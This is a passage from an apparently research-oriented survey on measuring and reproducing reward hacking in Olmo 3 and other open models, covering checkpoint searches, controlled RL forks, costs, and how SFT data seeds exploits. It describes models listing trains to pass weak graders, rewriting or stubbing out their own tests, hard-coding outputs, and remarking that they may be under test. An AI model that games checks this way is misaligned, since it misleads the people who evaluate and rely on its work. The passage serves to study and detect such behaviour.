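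Olmo 3.1 also did much worse on the easiest puzzles. Its score fell from 99% to 81%, or about 45 more failures, only two of which were shortcuts. Badly formatted answers don't explain the fall, because 98% of both models' answers were valid as code. A general decline in logic doesn't explain it either, because Ettinger and colleagues report that the model's score on ZebraLogic, another set of logic puzzles, rose from 76.0 to 80.1. Whatever caused the failures may also have caused the shortcuts, since a model that finds the rule less often may fall back on listing trains more often.

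A difference in the testing setup is another possibility. Helff and colleagues give a price for running Olmo 3 32B but had no pricing information for Olmo 3.1, so the two models may have run on different services with different settings. Testing both on the same machine would be an easy way to check this.

The train puzzles don't appear in the reinforcement learning data that Ai2 lists either. The mathematics set includes some logic puzzles, but they involve things like chips on a grid. If the list is complete, Ai2's graders never rewarded Olmo 3.1 for listing trains. The model might still have learned a more general habit of exploiting graders from other tasks, for example by writing programs that fit only the tests. This explanation would need evidence that Olmo 3.1 exploits Ai2's own graders more often than Olmo 3 does.

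The comparison uses one training run and one answer per puzzle. Sampling more answers would give a more precise rate for these two models, but finding out how often longer training has this effect would require more training runs.

A comparison of two DeepSeek models found a much larger difference but has a weaker design. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.4–0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 12–16% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tasks. Both started from the same base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on SFT, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning, so their training differed in much more than length. The researchers say this is not a clean test of a single change.

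### A model for comparing stages

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows how to compare training stages more carefully, though the study isn't about exploits. Laubrock examines whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text, and how later training changes their answers. The models include OLMo 2 7B at four stages (base, SFT, DPO and final) and three versions of Olmo 3 7B.

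Every checkpoint judged the same texts with an identical plain prompt. Finished models normally receive questions in a chat format that base models haven't learned, so changing the format along with the checkpoint would make their effects hard to separate. Laubrock asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two possible answers, and left out cases in which a model gave those answers less than 30% of its probability. Without this cutoff, a base model that wasn't answering the question could look like a poor judge.

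Laubrock compared the checkpoints text by text and corrected for the number of comparisons. To estimate the uncertainty in each difference, Laubrock repeatedly resampled the texts, keeping related ones together.

On average, later training made the models' answers worse at separating human from AI texts. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a Swiss open model, the change came during SFT, not reinforcement learning.

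Most of this design would work for studying exploits. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 1,000 puzzles. On 20 of them only the later checkpoint takes a shortcut, and on six only the earlier one does. If the checkpoints were equally prone to shortcuts, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The format problem also disappears within the reinforcement learning stage, where every checkpoint uses the same chat format. The main difference is that a study of exploits would take more compute, because it needs complete answers, whereas Laubrock could read each judgment from the probability of the next word.

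### Searching inside the reinforcement learning stage

Each existing comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints covers only two points in training. Khalifa and colleagues scored exploits at three stages, but used Qwen models. No published study appears to have scored exploits at a series of checkpoints from within the reinforcement learning stage of an Olmo or Tülu model.

The 32B Think run is a good candidate because its shortcut rate seems to have risen somewhere in a known stretch of 1,550 steps. The threshold of 5 percentage points that Lyu and colleagues use is too high here, because Olmo 3.1's rate was only 2.8% even on hard puzzles. The search could go as follows:

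1. **List the checkpoints.** Look up the branch names for both Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 to see which steps between 750 and 2,300 are available.
2. **Fix the test.** Choose 1,000 new hard puzzles, since that is where shortcuts were most common. Use the same puzzles, prompt, sampling settings, length limit and software for every checkpoint.
3. **Fix the rule.** One option is to date the onset to the first of two consecutive checkpoints with at least ten more shortcuts than the DPO checkpoint, a rise of 1 percentage point.
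4. **Test the ends.** Score the SFT and DPO checkpoints as well as steps 750 and 2,300. If the SFT or DPO checkpoint already takes shortcuts, the habit began before reinforcement learning. If step 2,300 no longer differs from step 750, there is nothing to date.
5. **Search coarsely, then finely.** Test widely spaced checkpoints first, then every checkpoint around the first rise.
6. **Read the flagged answers.** Hide the step numbers from the readers, and record how many puzzles each checkpoint solves as well as how many shortcuts it takes.

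The rule in step 3 would work well for large changes. If the DPO checkpoint takes no shortcuts, a checkpoint with a true shortcut rate of 2.8% would almost always reach ten shortcuts, and one with a rate of 0.2% almost never would. A checkpoint with a true rate of 1% would reach ten only about half the time, so if the rate rose slowly, the estimate of when shortcuts began would be uncertain.

If Ai2 had saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, testing all 30 between the two releases would take at least 450 million tokens. That estimate uses Olmo 3.1's average of about 15,000 tokens per puzzle, and hard puzzles probably need more. Testing every 200 steps and then testing the remaining checkpoints in one of those intervals would take ten tests and about 150 million tokens. Repeatedly halving the interval would take about five tests, but one misleading result could lead to searching the wrong half.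 This method could also miss a rate that rose, fell and rose again.

Recording the share of solved puzzles would help test whether shortcuts are a fallback. The test should include some basic puzzles, because the score on hard ones has little room to fall. The fallback explanation becomes more likely if the score on basic puzzles starts to drop several hundred steps before shortcuts appear, and much less likely if shortcuts spread while that score is still near 99%.

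The train puzzles can only show when a habit appeared on tasks outside Ai2's listed training data. To find when models began exploiting Ai2's own graders, the researcher would need to repeat the search with questions from the reinforcement learning set. Requests with constraints are probably the best choice, because the constraint grader is public and the released models already show a fall in quality. For each checkpoint, the researcher would count answers that satisfy every constraint but ignore the request itself, if the same checkpoint answers that request well when the constraints are removed.

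## Rerunning the reinforcement learning stage with one thing changed

Saved checkpoints can show when an exploit began, but finding its cause takes a controlled rerun. The clearest example with an Olmo model is a pair of runs by Helff and colleagues on their train puzzles. Both runs started from the DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think 7B, used Ai2's default training setup and lasted about 500 steps. Only the grader differed. One used the weak grader, which rewards a list of trains as much as a rule, and the other used the strict renaming test.

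The researchers scored the answers with both graders throughout both runs. In the run with the weak grader, the two scores rose together at first, then separated sharply at around step 250. The weak grader's score kept climbing while the strict grader's leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the strict grader, the two scores stayed together to the end.

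Even a single pair of runs is good evidence that the weak grader caused the shortcuts. Luck can easily shift the step at which an exploit takes off, but it is much less likely to produce a gap that grows for 250 steps when nothing rewards the shortcuts. The starting model, puzzles and training method were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference.

But the separation at step 250 comes from a single run, and another run with the same weak grader might separate at step 150, or not within 500 steps. The flat line in the strict run also doesn't rule out exploits. The gap counts only answers that pass the weak grader and fail the strict one, so an exploit that passed both, such as describing each eastbound train by its cars, would have left the gap at zero.

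The two runs show that Ai2's recipe can teach a 7B model to list trains when the grader rewards it, but not that Ai2's own training taught any model this shortcut. Both runs used only puzzles about trains, which don't appear in the data Ai2 lists. The released Olmo 3 Think 7B came from the same DPO checkpoint but trained on Ai2's mix of tasks, and it took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

### Designing a fork

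A fork is a new training run that starts from a released checkpoint with one deliberate change. Several choices affect what you can learn from it, and most are hard to fix afterwards.

#### Where to start

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, argue for starting from models that have had no reinforcement learning, because earlier reinforcement learning could cause, change or hide the behavior under study. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which they describe as from the last generation of models before such training became standard. For Olmo 3, the same argument is a reason to start from the DPO checkpoint that Helff and colleagues used, or an earlier one.

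Wu and Tang's results suggest that the starting checkpoint matters more for interpreting an exploit than for whether one appears. They let models rewrite the function that tests their programs. After training, Phi rewrote it on 99.9% of test problems, Llama on 78.9%, and two Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning on 79.0% and 75.2%. But if a Qwen3 model cheats in the first few steps, nobody can tell whether it learned to in that run or earlier. Even Olmo's DPO checkpoint has this problem to some degree, because its SFT examples include answers from DeepSeek R1, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

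The starting checkpoint also determines which exploits a model can find. Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the base models they trained learned to exploit this. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT, never wrote the word during training, so its run looked the same as one with a perfect grader.

#### Planted or natural loopholes

A planted loophole is easier to study because the researcher knows exactly what the exploit looks like. Wu and Tang's models received a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiled and 3 more if it passed every test, and a script can detect when a model has replaced those tests. The setup is less realistic, however, because developers don't usually give a model write access to its own tests, as Wu and Tang acknowledge.

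Natural loopholes occur in graders that people really use, but someone has to decide which answers exploit them. Zhang wrote rules for separating programs with real bugs from programs that failed because of faulty tests. As the rules improved, the estimated share with real bugs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%, so a study that used only the first version would have overstated that share by nearly half.

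The train puzzles are a good compromise. Checking a rule only against the given examples is a common method that the researchers didn't design to be weak, but a program can still detect the exploit. Ai2's constraint grader is a similar option for Olmo because it checks only whether an answer meets the constraints.

#### Control runs

The basic control is a run with a strict grader. Wu and Tang instead kept the grader and removed write access to the tests during training. When they later gave these control models access, the models rewrote the tests on only 2.5% (Phi) and 1.9% (Llama) of problems, so the high rates came from training with access and not from the evaluation itself. Learning to cheat also made Phi worse at solving LeetCode problems. Without access to the tests, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% after the control run.

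A third kind of control uses a grader that makes errors at random, to separate the effect of a flaw the model can learn from the effect of a noisy reward. Egashira and colleagues' Olmo 3 7B reached 93.5% accuracy on decimal sums with a perfect grader and 87.4% with one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but ended at 2.0% with the grader that accepted "python".

#### How many runs

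Suppose a researcher does $n$ runs with a weak grader and $n$ with a strict one. If the grader made no difference, the chance that every weak-grader run would start exploiting before every strict-grader run is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

If the change has no effect on timing, the chance that every run of the version expected to exploit its grader first starts before every run of the other is 1 in 2 with one run of each, 1 in 20 with three and 1 in 70 with four. A run that never starts counts as last. By this measure, which ignores the size of the gap, the pair of runs on the train puzzles would be no evidence. Three runs of each are therefore a sensible minimum for claims about timing.

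Small effects take more runs to detect. Zhang ran five pairs, with the same random seed and questions within each pair, and could estimate the difference in pass rates to within about 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. A smaller difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

#### How often to look

Someone running a fork can save every answer and score it with both graders, so the estimate of when exploitation starts no longer depends on how often the run saves its weights. Egashira and colleagues measured error rates this way, using the 256 answers the model wrote at each step.

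In Wu and Tang's runs, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but mostly failed because they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten steps, they switched to solving the problems honestly. Around step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became their dominant behavior. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. A researcher who saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps would have missed this sequence and seen only that the model had learned to cheat by step 100.

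Saved weights are still useful for trying the model on other tasks later. A 7B model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving a copy every 20 steps of a 500-step run takes about 350 gigabytes. Saving the optimizer state as well takes several times more space, but a later fork can then continue from any of those points without the mismatch that affects forks from Ai2's files.

#### When to stop

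Every run should have the same number of steps, fixed in advance. If Helff and colleagues had stopped at step 200, they would have reported that the weak grader did no harm. Zhang worried that 400 steps might be too few, wrote down what would count as growth, and then did further runs of 800 steps.

Time limits are riskier than step limits because they can cut short the runs that went most wrong. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues allowed each run four hours, and 18 runs ended before the planned 300 steps, one of them at step 186. Some of the collapsing models had begun to write very long answers, which slowed their runs. A run that reaches the last step without exploiting its grader should count as "no onset by step 500", because leaving it out would make exploitation seem to start earlier and happen more often than it does.

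### Why some weak graders do little harm

Other controlled runs on open models show that models often don't learn to exploit a flawed grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of flaws, comparing seven kinds.

| Study | Starting models | What was weak about the grading | Steps | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
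| Helff and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think 7B after DPO | Accepted lists of trains | 500 | 1 | Exploit from about step 250 |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | Let the model rewrite its tests | 200 | 5 | Exploit from about step 25 |
| Zhang | Three models of 1B to 1.5B | About 3 tests per task, not 105 | 400 | 5 | No growth in wrong programs |
| Egashira and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 1.7B base models | Several planted flaws | 500 | 3 for the main settings | Ranged from a short delay to collapse |
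| Arunkumar and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Phi-3.5-mini | Seven kinds of flaw | 150 | 1 or 2 | Two kinds exploited |

#### A trick has to work on many questions

On the tasks where Zhang's weak tests were leakiest, 46% of rewarded programs failed the thorough tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Even so, training on the weak tests only slightly reduced the model's performance on new problems. The upper bound on the drop was 0.75 percentage points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set before training.

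The 800-step runs showed no growth either, but the evidence is stronger for deepseek-coder-1.3b than for Llama-3.2-1B. The deepseek-coder runs would probably have revealed a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. The Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

The training method explains much of this. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one that passes, so the update doesn't favor it over a correct one in the same group. The update favors only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. Even then, the updates didn't reinforce any single habit. On the task that most persistently rewarded wrong programs, all 55 programs with verified bugs were different.

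Listing the trains is a different kind of wrong answer because it earns the same reward as a correct rule and works on every puzzle, including those the model can't solve. Each hard puzzle then reinforces the habit of listing. This probably accounts for most of the difference between the two results, though the models, tasks and answer lengths also differed.

#### Honest reward has to be scarce

Across all the finished models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the idea that models exploit a grader when they can't earn reward honestly, but hard puzzles differ from easy ones in other ways.

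Wu and Tang tested the idea more directly, first by switching to easier programming problems. Phi then kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, while Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to it. They then capped how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the cap from 50 to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to cheating. The cap provides better evidence than the change in difficulty because it reduces honest reward without changing the problems.

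It also suggests a variation on the train puzzles that would take little compute. A researcher could keep the weak grader and use only basic puzzles, most of which a capable model can solve. If the two scores stayed close to each other for 500 steps, the weak grader alone would not be enough to produce the exploit.

#### What else comes with the rewarded behavior

Egashira and colleagues did 51 runs in which the grader accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase, with a different phrase in each run. For each phrase they calculated a conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest. Four of the phrases show the range of results for Olmo 3 7B.

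| Phrase the grader accepted | Share of answers with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Share of correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases occur naturally in worked sums. The model learned to use them while still doing the arithmetic, but it stopped improving too early because it was already getting full reward. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat them instead of answering. "Let me verify" did almost no damage, and the trained model rarely wrote it. This is a little surprising, because every answer with that phrase would still have earned reward. Presumably correct answers without the phrase were more common at the start and became dominant first.

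Some flaws are also hard to exploit on purpose. When the grader accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths, the model mostly failed to write answers in that range. In most of these runs, the grader accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, which was slower but otherwise normal.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the weak grader and a perfect one. Using the perfect grader at one step in ten rescued most of the runs that had stopped improving too early, but the run with "python" still collapsed unless they used it at every second step. In most cases the model kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. This would be worth testing on the train puzzles, where a list can't easily be combined with a rule, so occasional strict grading might help only if it removes the exploit.

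#### A generous grader can still rank answers correctly

Arunkumar and colleagues studied a task with a perfect strict check. To explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, the model names which of ten features, such as the user's role, determined the decision. The policy is a program with 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered in each case.

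One weak grader checked only whether the features the model named were enough to settle the decision, so naming every feature always passed. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 with this grader, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late answer, it named eight features when only three mattered. Two runs with a perfect grader ended with true scores of 0.838 and 0.905.

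Other graders were wrong just as consistently but did little harm. Training with a grader that used an outdated policy with one rule missing led to true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. Training with a language-model judge led to a true score of 0.865, even though the judge initially scored answers at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731.

The update compares answers within a group, so if a judge adds 0.15 to every answer's score, subtracting the group's average removes the error. Errors matter when they put a worse answer above a better one. The researchers define selection error as the chance of this happening for a random pair of answers that differ in quality. Before training, it was 0.208 for the grader that checked only sufficiency and 0.090 for the judge on the training policies.

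They then found that the loss in true score, compared with the perfect grader, roughly followed

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u.$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which answers in a group got different rewards, so that the model could learn from them. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for graders that scored answers too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. For the judge, which on average scored the training examples slightly too low, $s$ was 0.090 and $u$ was 0.83. The formula gives a loss of about 0.06, but the actual loss was 0.006.

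The factor $u$ matters because a useless grader can also be harmless. One grader checked whether the model's decision was right but ignored its reasons. Its selection error was 0.504, no better than chance. But nearly every answer gave the right decision, so the rewards were tied and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The model's true score ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started. OlmoRL would behave differently because it keeps drawing questions until it finds groups with mixed rewards, so the few answers that differed would determine the whole update.

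The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, two models and several training settings. Training with the sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten repeats, and in seven of them by more than chance would easily explain. However, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. When they gave Phi-3.5-mini more SFT first, raising its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, its drop grew from 0.017 to 0.087. A model may need some skill at a task before it can learn to exploit the grader.

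A researcher could run the same audit for an Olmo fork before training, by collecting pairs of answers of known quality and measuring how often Ai2's judge prefers the worse one. The result would help rank graders by risk, but it would not predict the size of the damage, and it would not have shown that Zhang's weak tests were harmless.

### What a fork costs

Ettinger and colleagues price an hour on one H100, the type of GPU Ai2 used, at $2. At that rate, the most expensive fork costs several hundred times as much as the cheapest. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the computing time for each Olmo 3 model. Two studies unrelated to exploits give prices for smaller runs. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes training 7B and 8B models on four GPUs, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes training 7B and 32B models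 on larger clusters.

| One run | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or 8B, *Context-Aware RL* | 4 for 60 to 72 hours | 240 to 288 | $480 to $576 |
| 7B reasoning, *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 for 19 hours | 608 | $1,216 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B on train puzzles, Helff and colleagues | 64 for 48 hours | 3,072 | $6,144 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, Ai2's DPO and RL | – | 10,046 | $20,092 |
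| 32B reasoning, *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 256 for 44 hours | 11,264 | $22,528 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Ai2's longer RL | 224 for 21 days | 112,896 | $225,792 |

The four-GPU runs used H200s, which are newer and usually cost more to rent, so their real price would be somewhat higher. Ai2's 7B figure includes DPO, so it is an upper limit for the reinforcement learning alone.

The cost of the train puzzle runs is uncertain because Helff and colleagues write that they trained "for about 500 steps per run using 64 H100 GPUs for about 48h". This most naturally means 48 hours for each run, or 6.1 GPU-hours per step, but it could mean 48 hours for both, or 3.1 GPU-hours per step. Ai2's own 7B training, which used the same model and similar settings, took at most 7.2 GPU-hours per step over 1,400 steps. This makes 48 hours per run more plausible, in which case the two runs would have cost about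 $12,300 in total.

Three runs with each grader would then cost about $37,000. A researcher could reduce this to about $25,000 by training once with the weak grader to step 200, saving the weights and optimizer state, and starting all six runs from there. That takes 2,000 steps instead of 3,000. But because the six runs would share their first 200 steps, they would show only how much the later part of training varies. They would also test whether introducing a strict grader late can prevent an exploit, rather than whether using one from the start can.

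Failed runs add to the cost. Morrison and colleagues report that 91% to 93% of Ai2's computing time for reinforcement learning went to development, which includes failed runs and searches for good settings. An outsider who reuses Ai2's settings avoids most of this. But Ettinger and colleagues lost at least a day of the original five-day 32B run to instability, so it would be optimistic to budget for six runs and expect them all to finish.

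#### What smaller forks give up

The easiest way to save money is to limit answer length, because generating answers takes most of the computing. During the 32B Think model's training after SFT, generating answers used 87% of the energy, and the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about 75% of the time. Olmo 3's reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Egashira and colleagues allowed 2,048, and Zhang allowed 640.

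A low limit on answer length could prevent the behavior a researcher is looking for. When Helff and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini their 1,000 puzzles, it took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. If models need long reasoning before they stop looking for a rule and write a list instead, a fork limited to short answers might never show the exploit. The result comes from another company's finished model, so it is only a hint about training, but it is a reason to test the limit before relying on it.

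Smaller runs also produce fewer answers, so a rare exploit is less likely to appear. A run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step produces 128,000 answers. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer has about a 12% chance of appearing in such a run, compared with about 50% in Ai2's full 7B run. This matters a great deal for natural loopholes but hardly at all for planted ones, because the researcher can plant a loophole that the model already triggers.

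Arunkumar and colleagues did all their original runs on one laptop in about 30 hours. They managed this by training a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Making the adapter more than five times larger changed the loss only from 0.084 to 0.083. But even the larger adapter had only 7.3 million weights, on a model with 4 billion, so this doesn't show that training all the weights would give the same result.

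Most small forks also train on only one kind of task. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that mixing tasks prevents some exploits, and a fork trained only on puzzles or only on sums can't test that. The useful experiments that need the least compute probably compare several graders on a small model to see which flaws it exploits. A few longer runs from the Olmo 3 DPO checkpoint, with Ai2's mix of tasks and full-length answers, could then show when the model starts exploiting the worst of those flaws.

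Repeating the whole Olmo 3.1 run is too expensive for most outside researchers. It took about 1,550 steps at roughly $146 each, and comparing three runs with each grader would cost about $1.4 million. Searching the released checkpoints first could make this much cheaper. If the search narrowed the rise in shortcuts to 200 steps, a fork covering only those steps would cost about $29,000, and six forks would cost less than one full run.

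## Separating reinforcement learning from what the model learned earlier

A fork can show that a weak grader makes an exploit spread, but the model may have learned the exploit before reinforcement learning began. If an Olmo model starts writing lookup tables at step 300, its pretraining data may have contained similar programs. It may have learned to write them from another model's answers during SFT, or from preference pairs that favored them during DPO. Or the model may have first written one by chance during reinforcement learning and passed the tests with it.

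Each origin predicts something different.

| Origin | What saved checkpoints should show | What the same reinforcement learning should do from different starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already writes a few lookup tables | The exploit spreads from the base, SFT and DPO models |
| Answers copied in SFT | The rate rises between the base and SFT models | It spreads much sooner from the SFT model than from the base model |
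| Preference pairs | The rate rises between the SFT and DPO models | It spreads sooner from the DPO model than from the SFT model |
| Reinforcement learning | No earlier checkpoint writes them at a measurable rate | Onsets vary widely, in no consistent order |

The difference between finding an exploit during reinforcement learning and having learned it earlier is a matter of degree, because every exploit that training reinforces had some probability beforehand. With 512 answers per step, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 200 steps to appear on average. If SFT raises its probability to 1 in 1,000, it takes about two. In both cases, reinforcement learning then makes the exploit more common.

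### One habit traced through every stage

No published study appears to have traced an exploit through all of Olmo 3's stages, but *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* traces a different behavior. Olmo 3 sometimes writes in its reasoning that it may be under test. The researchers ran the same 444 safety prompts, such as harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks, eight times each on checkpoints from every stage. A language model flagged the reasoning that mentioned a test.

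The habit appeared in only about 1.2% of the reasoning at the end of pretraining. It was common during SFT, fell sharply after DPO and rose by about half during reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the DPO model with the final one would have credited reinforcement learning with a habit that SFT had already taught. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* also reports reversals between Olmo 3's training stages in how the model uses hints and whether it admits to using them.

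The SFT data explain the first rise well. Of the SFT answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% mentioned a test. DeepSeek R1 wrote those answers, and Olmo apparently learned to mention tests from them.

The fall during DPO is harder to explain. The preferred answers mentioned a test 8% of the time and the rejected ones only 1.6%, so the pairs should have encouraged the habit. The researchers suggest that it fell because 8% is still lower than 21%. But as a commenter on the post objected, DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the overall rate shouldn't matter. Perhaps the preferred answers differed in some other way that discouraged the habit. Counting exploits in the preference pairs would therefore not be enough, and the checkpoints before and after DPO would still need to be measured.

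The researchers tested ten checkpoints from the 32B reinforcement learning run, between steps 50 and 2,300, and anyone looking for exploits could use the same ones. Ai2 released only one DPO checkpoint, so nobody can tell when a change happened during that stage without rerunning it.

The outside rerun by cbai-eval-awareness of the first 100 SFT steps shows the first rise in more detail, which happened somewhere between the base model and step 1,000. The rerun follows Ai2's data order, so a researcher could list every example the model saw between steps 25 and 50 and search them for lookup tables. A second rerun without those examples would test whether they contributed to the rise.

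### How a few bad examples can surface later

An exploit that a model learns from SFT examples may not show up at the SFT checkpoint. For their arithmetic puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues used example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, so about 190 cheating solutions got into the data.

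After SFT on this data, the models still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had learned to cheat. A researcher with only the saved checkpoints would have dated the exploit to reinforcement learning, which is correct in the sense that it spread then.

But the SFT examples were a necessary part of the cause, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero throughout. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles by the end, more than with any other remedy they tried.

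They also varied the share of cheating examples, keeping the SFT set at 2,000 solutions. Three small models generally started cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples cheated than when 5% did. The share of cheating examples may matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time after an SFT set with 100 cheating examples out of 2,000, but less than 20% of the time after the larger set, which had about 190 out of 15,600. The two experiments also differed in the amount of SFT, so this comparison is only suggestive. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, so including cheating examples in SFT doesn't guarantee that a model will.

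The form of an exploit can be a clue to its origin. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen cheating examples, almost always rewrote the test file so that any answer passed. But the two models differ in size. And on ordinary coding problems, models trained on the puzzle hard-coded the outputs, so an exploit can come from supervised fine-tuning without resembling anything in the fine-tuning data.

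A mostly honest set of examples can also reduce cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same puzzle with example solutions, 10% of which involve cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the test results quickly led to cheating. With an added reward learned from the examples, the model cheated very little and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on true correctness.

#### Other models' answers in Olmo 3's data

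Olmo 3's SFT data could contain exploits for the same reason the puzzle data could. Ettinger and colleagues had QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers to each of a large set of Python problems and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1, which a lookup table could also pass. For requests with constraints, they kept the QwQ-32B answers that satisfied the checking programs, which could include answers containing little but the required keywords. These two kinds of data make up about 36% of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7B Think model.

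The graders in reinforcement learning work much like these filters, so they would probably reward any exploits the filters let through. The number of such exploits is unknown, but researchers could estimate it without training a model by running stricter tests on a random sample of the Python answers and having people or a language model check whether the constraint answers address the request.

The DPO pairs carry a different risk. Their preferred answers come from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, with no check that the preferred answers are correct. If the larger model sometimes writes an exploit that the smaller one can't write, DPO will favor the exploit. About 23,000 of the 200,000 pairs for the Think models are programming problems, and about as many are requests with constraints.

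### The same reinforcement learning from different starting points

To find out what each earlier stage contributed, a researcher can run identical reinforcement learning starting from the base, SFT and DPO models. Ettinger and colleagues did two of these three runs for the 7B Think model, training the SFT and DPO models for 1,000 steps each on the final mix of tasks. They measured benchmark scores rather than exploits.

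| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Constraints (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT and DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On constraints, DPO made little difference to the end result, as the two models finished at about the same level. In programming, the DPO model kept part of its lead. Exploit rates could follow either pattern. If they ended up equal, reinforcement learning would have largely overridden the difference between the starting models, while a lasting gap would suggest that DPO mattered. However, these scores come from one run per model, and an exploit's onset varies so much that each starting point would need several runs.

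A difference in onset could also reflect ability. Models tend to exploit a grader when they rarely earn reward honestly, and a base model solves fewer problems than an SFT model. It might therefore turn to lookup tables sooner even if the SFT data contained none. Choosing questions separately for each model, so that both solve them equally often, would reduce this problem, but the models would then train on different questions. Ettinger and colleagues faced the same choice when they removed easy questions. They tried the SFT model with questions filtered for each starting point and got similar results. An experiment on exploits could include the same check.

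Ai2's RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, are the obvious candidates for the missing third case, but as released they aren't a fair comparison. They used simpler prompts, because the base model did much worse with the format that the later models expect. They also had different math questions and a lower limit on answer length. The code and constraint versions are the closest match, since Ai2 drew their questions from the Think set. A researcher could make the comparison fairer by training the SFT and DPO models with RL-Zero's questions, prompts and length limit.

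The base model's training data could still affect the results of RL-Zero. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on two early base models with different training data, and the one with too little reasoning data didn't learn to write longer answers or to go back and check its work.

### What random rewards can rule out

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior even when the rewards carry no information about its answers. To measure this effect, researchers replace the grader with a coin toss. Each answer gets 1 or 0 at random, so its expected advantage is

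$$\mathbb{E}[A_i]=\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}=0,$$

whatever it says. On average, the rewards favor no answer over another. In any one step, however, some answers are lucky, and training makes them more likely. Over hundreds of steps the model can drift.

#### The dispute over Qwen and OLMo

Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made surprising gains when trained with random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and argued that the model was recalling problems from pretraining. Given only the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could complete the rest for many problems in an older benchmark but for none in a newer one. The model had also scored better with a plainer prompt before any training, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format.

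To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse at arithmetic.

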